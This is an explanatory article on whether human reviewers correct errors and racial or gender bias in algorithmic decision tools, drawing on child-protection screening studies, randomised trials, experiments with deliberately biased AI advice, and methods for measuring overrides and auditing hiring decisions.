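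To correct an error, an overseer has to notice it, know what the right decision would be and be free to make it. If she notices half of the errors, knows the right decision in 70% of those cases and, when she does, feels able to override the system 80% of the time, she corrects only 28% of the errors (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8). She will also sometimes overturn a decision that was right.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. (The numbers are invented.) After a recruiter's review, the share of each group that is wrongly rejected is

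final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Here *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the recruiter corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. If *c* is 28% and *w* is 2% for both sexes, the final error rates are 16% for women and 9% for men. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to seven, so equal care for both groups reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

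A biased recruiter can make the results worse. If she corrects only 10% of the tool's errors about women and overturns 5% of its correct decisions about them, the error rate for women rises to 22% and the gap widens to 13 points.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

The best-studied example of human oversight is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records on the family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether the child would be placed in foster care or reported again. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the screen marked an investigation as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without one.

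For more than a year, a software fault gave the tool wrong values for some inputs, often zeros, so some families' scores came out too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used 11,802 reports to compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

The staff clearly used the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct score made an investigation mandatory. They didn't follow the tool blindly, though, and investigated only 57% of the cases marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases marked as mandatory.

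Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After these investigations, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and 15% of the others. Staff showed no clear ability to recognise families whose scores were too high, except at the very top of the scale. Scores that are too high are the more important error for someone worried about needless investigations of minority families.

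The study shows that staff used information besides the score, but it doesn't show how many errors they corrected. Some families the tool wrongly marked as mandatory may have needed an investigation anyway, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. A software fault is easier to catch than bias because staff could open the county's records and find the earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero. But if people report Black families more readily than white ones, the same records would seem to confirm an inflated score.

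### The dispute over the racial gaps

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked whether staff made the county's racial gap larger or smaller than the tool would have made it alone. The tool has never decided alone, so they imagined a rule under which the county investigates every family with a score of 15 or more, the range that the screen labels high-risk. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations:

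| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (imagined) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The original figures were 9 points for staff with the tool and 20 for the tool alone, so the main finding held up. A claim about accuracy did not hold up, because the tool alone had first looked 4.5 points more accurate than the staff but looked 2 points less accurate with the new data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer say which is more accurate.

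The imagined rule is stricter than the staff were, which could account for some of the gap. In the corrected data, about 59% of these children would have been investigated under the rule, while staff investigated about 47%. But the tool marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children as mandatory cases, so investigating only those children would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points, more than the staff's.

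Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021. Many said the tool scored families too high if they had a long record of contact with public services, and some complained that it left out the new allegation. One caseworker wanted to close a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Five caseworkers thought biased reporting affected the scores and tried to adjust for it. The researchers had shown the staff the racial figures before asking how they made fair decisions, so some of these explanations may be hindsight.

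*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The paper compares staff decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mainly among families with the highest scores. It also reduced the racial gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half.

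In this account the tool corrected the staff's decisions, whereas Cheng and colleagues report that staff corrected the tool's. Both could be true, because this study compares staff using the tool with staff working without it, while Cheng and colleagues compare them with the tool alone. The studies do conflict on whether the tool changed the gap in practice. Stapleton and colleagues' figures show almost no change, and a working paper on the software fault, whose abstract appears on The Talking Machines, doesn't show a change either.

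Rittenhouse and colleagues cover more years and allow for differences in the allegations and the children's ages, so their estimate is probably better. But they have no comparison group for the decision to investigate, and another change in the county around 2016 could have contributed. Two of the three researchers also helped design the tool.

A smaller racial gap in investigations isn't necessarily fairer, because an investigation can protect a child or frighten a family for no reason, and the need for one may differ between groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared Black and white children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. Before the tool, staff were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate the Black children, and this gap shrank too. The researchers report fewer mistaken investigations and fewer missed cases for both races, but they judge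 mistakes by whether the child was later removed from home. The child protection system and the courts decide on removals, and those decisions could have the same bias.

### Two randomised trials

Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county, reported in *Better Together*. From November 2020 to March 2022, child protection teams could see a risk score for only some families, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score predicted foster care within two years, mostly from the family's earlier contact with the agency. It didn't use the new allegation, which a team of about five people read and discussed.

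Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Grimon and Mills had put the reduction at 29% in an earlier draft. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit also improved, by a small but statistically significant amount.

With the score, the teams chose different families to investigate, but not more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved people the work of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new report.

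Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other low-risk children, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

Decisions were never left to the tool alone in this trial either, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. In a simulation, relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams' decisions did. The teams with the score achieved slightly better health outcomes than the most favourable estimate for the tool alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

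Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a similar trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, they arranged more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. These supervisors seem to have brought their decisions closer to the score, while the Colorado teams used it to decide what else to look at.

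Both trials suggest that professionals can use a reasonably good score well. Neither gave staff a deliberately biased score, so they can't show whether staff would have noticed one.

### When researchers bias the advice on purpose

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians catch bias in AI, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's opinion, which for three of the six came from a model the researchers had made biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients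 aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps meant to explain the model's opinions.

| Help from AI | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of these. That gain could be chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps for the age-based model highlighted bones instead of lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Explanations also did little to help people debug image models when they hadn't been told what to look for.

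The clinicians had the patients' symptoms and laboratory results, so they had grounds to disagree with the model. But they were answering a survey about patients they would never treat. On a ward they could have ordered another test or asked a colleague, though they might also have had less time to think.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some had a discriminatory system, and others had one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Choices made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected them. In later interviews, participants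 said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that professionals needed guidance on when to override the AI system.

At the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the advice was poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations first made people 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job. The researchers found their participants online, so practising recruiters might behave differently, but the results from professionals in Italy and Germany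 give little reason to expect them to do much better.

### Why oversight worked better in child protection

The child protection staff knew they had information that the tool lacked. The Colorado county had deliberately kept the tool's inputs narrow, and managers trained staff with examples where the score would be misleading. For instance, a family with no history might get a low score, but a clear allegation of sexual abuse still required an investigation.

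The applicants in the Washington experiment had similar qualifications, so no one could tell from a single case that a recommendation was wrong. Real recruiters often have the same problem. Suppose a tool chooses between equally qualified men and women, one pair at a time, and picks the man 60% of the time. Over 20 pairs, it would pick 12 men on average instead of 10, but a fair tool would also pick at least 12 men about a quarter of the time. Someone who reviews one case at a time can catch an absurd score but is unlikely to notice a moderate bias.

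Time probably matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing people rely more on automated advice when under time pressure or when the task is complex. The Colorado teams could discuss difficult reports, and nearly all the benefit of the score came from complex cases, including those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss.

Allegheny's staff had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well, since they might never learn to interpret the records without a score. An agency could let new staff practise without the tool first, and repeat the exercise occasionally.

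The hotline staff in Allegheny never learned what happened to the families, so feedback doesn't explain the good results there. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that this gave the staff little opportunity to improve. With feedback, they might have become better at recognising scores that were too high.

Incentives can discourage overrides. A caseworker who overrides a high score may have to explain her decision if the child is later hurt, but she probably won't be questioned if she follows a score that is too high and the family is investigated needlessly. Allegheny's staff overrode many high scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, which suggests that supervisors gave it fairly readily.

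The studies also tested different kinds of advice. The scores in Allegheny and Colorado were usually informative, while researchers in the other studies designed the advice to mislead. None of the studies varied time, training, feedback and incentives separately in a real workplace, so it isn't clear which matters most.

### Ben Green's objection

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they let a government defend a flawed system by promising that a person will check it. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker gets the blame instead of the officials who chose the system.

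Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Green doesn't propose removing the people who oversee the algorithm.

One reply is that Green underestimates what people can do. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the freedom to contradict the tool reduced the harm from Allegheny's wrong scores, and the two trials also had good results. Another reply is that Article 14 doesn't leave everything to the overseer, because the AI Act separately requires providers to check their data for bias. A government could also buy a flawed system without promising any oversight, leaving the people it affects with nobody to reconsider their case.

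These replies weaken the claim that oversight generally fails, but they don't meet Green's demand for evidence. The professionals in Italy and Germany could override the AI, yet the discrimination continued. Their role would have satisfied a law that required only a qualified person with the power to override. The Colorado and Northampton trials are close to the kind of evidence Green wants, but they tested particular tools used by particular staff, so a bank couldn't cite them to show that its loan officers will catch a biased credit model.

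### Measuring whether overrides help

An organisation can test how well its staff oversee an AI tool if it keeps the right records. Staff should write down their own judgement before they see the tool's score, then their final decision and the reason for any override. Without the first judgement, nobody can tell whether a person agreed with the tool independently or deferred to its score.

The next step is to find out which decisions were right and count the results for each group. Suppose a hospital follows 1,000 women and 1,000 men whom a model assessed for heart attacks (again with invented numbers).

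| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors that doctors corrected | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Errors that doctors introduced | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Errors after the doctors' review | 63 | 30 | 93 |

Of the 35 overrides, 21 were right, so the review reduced the number of errors. But it helped only the men, and the gap between the sexes grew from 20 errors to 33. Only 15 of the overrides were for women, so the result could be due to chance, and the hospital should collect more cases before it concludes that its doctors are biased.

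Often no one can find out which decision was right. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have missed a hearing. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a way to estimate the effect of overrides despite this gap. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. An average over all judges would not show the few whose overrides improved on the algorithm.

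The outcome used to judge staff also matters. Allegheny's tool predicts foster care placement, while its staff try to judge whether a child is safe now. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring staff on what the tool predicts to judging players at "a game they are not actually playing". Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using hospital records, which were available to neither the tool nor the teams.

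An organisation can also give staff old cases with known answers and deliberately wrong scores, much as Jabbour and colleagues did, and count how many of the errors staff catch for each group. Staff should know that such tests take place, and nobody should put a false score on a live case.

### Sending the right cases to a reviewer

Professionals can't study every decision closely, so software could pick out the ones where bias is most likely to have changed the result. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for this. For each applicant, the software changes the protected traits and their close proxies to the values of the most favoured group, leaves the qualifications alone and runs the hiring model again. The difference is

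Δ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)

where *s*(*x*) is the original score and *s*(*x*′) is the score after the change. If an applicant fails with the first score but would pass with the second, the software sends the case to a reviewer. The cases with the largest differences come first.

Barach tested the method on census records, using high income as a stand-in for a successful job application. Reviewing the first 5% of decisions in the method's order found 55% of the people the model had harmed, compared with 6% when choosing cases by group membership.

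The comparison favors the method because Barach counts people as harmed if changing their traits and proxies reverses the decision, and the software checks for the same reversal. The method can't find harm from a proxy that nobody listed, so a recruiter should help write the list. The test included no human reviewers. Real reviewers might trust the flags as readily as others trust scores. An employer could guard against this by mixing in unflagged cases and hiding both the flag and the score until the reviewer has made a decision.

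In Barach's test, even correcting every flagged decision didn't make selection rates equal, because qualifications such as education were correlated with the protected traits. Reviewing more files wouldn't change that, so the employer would have to reconsider which qualifications the job needs.
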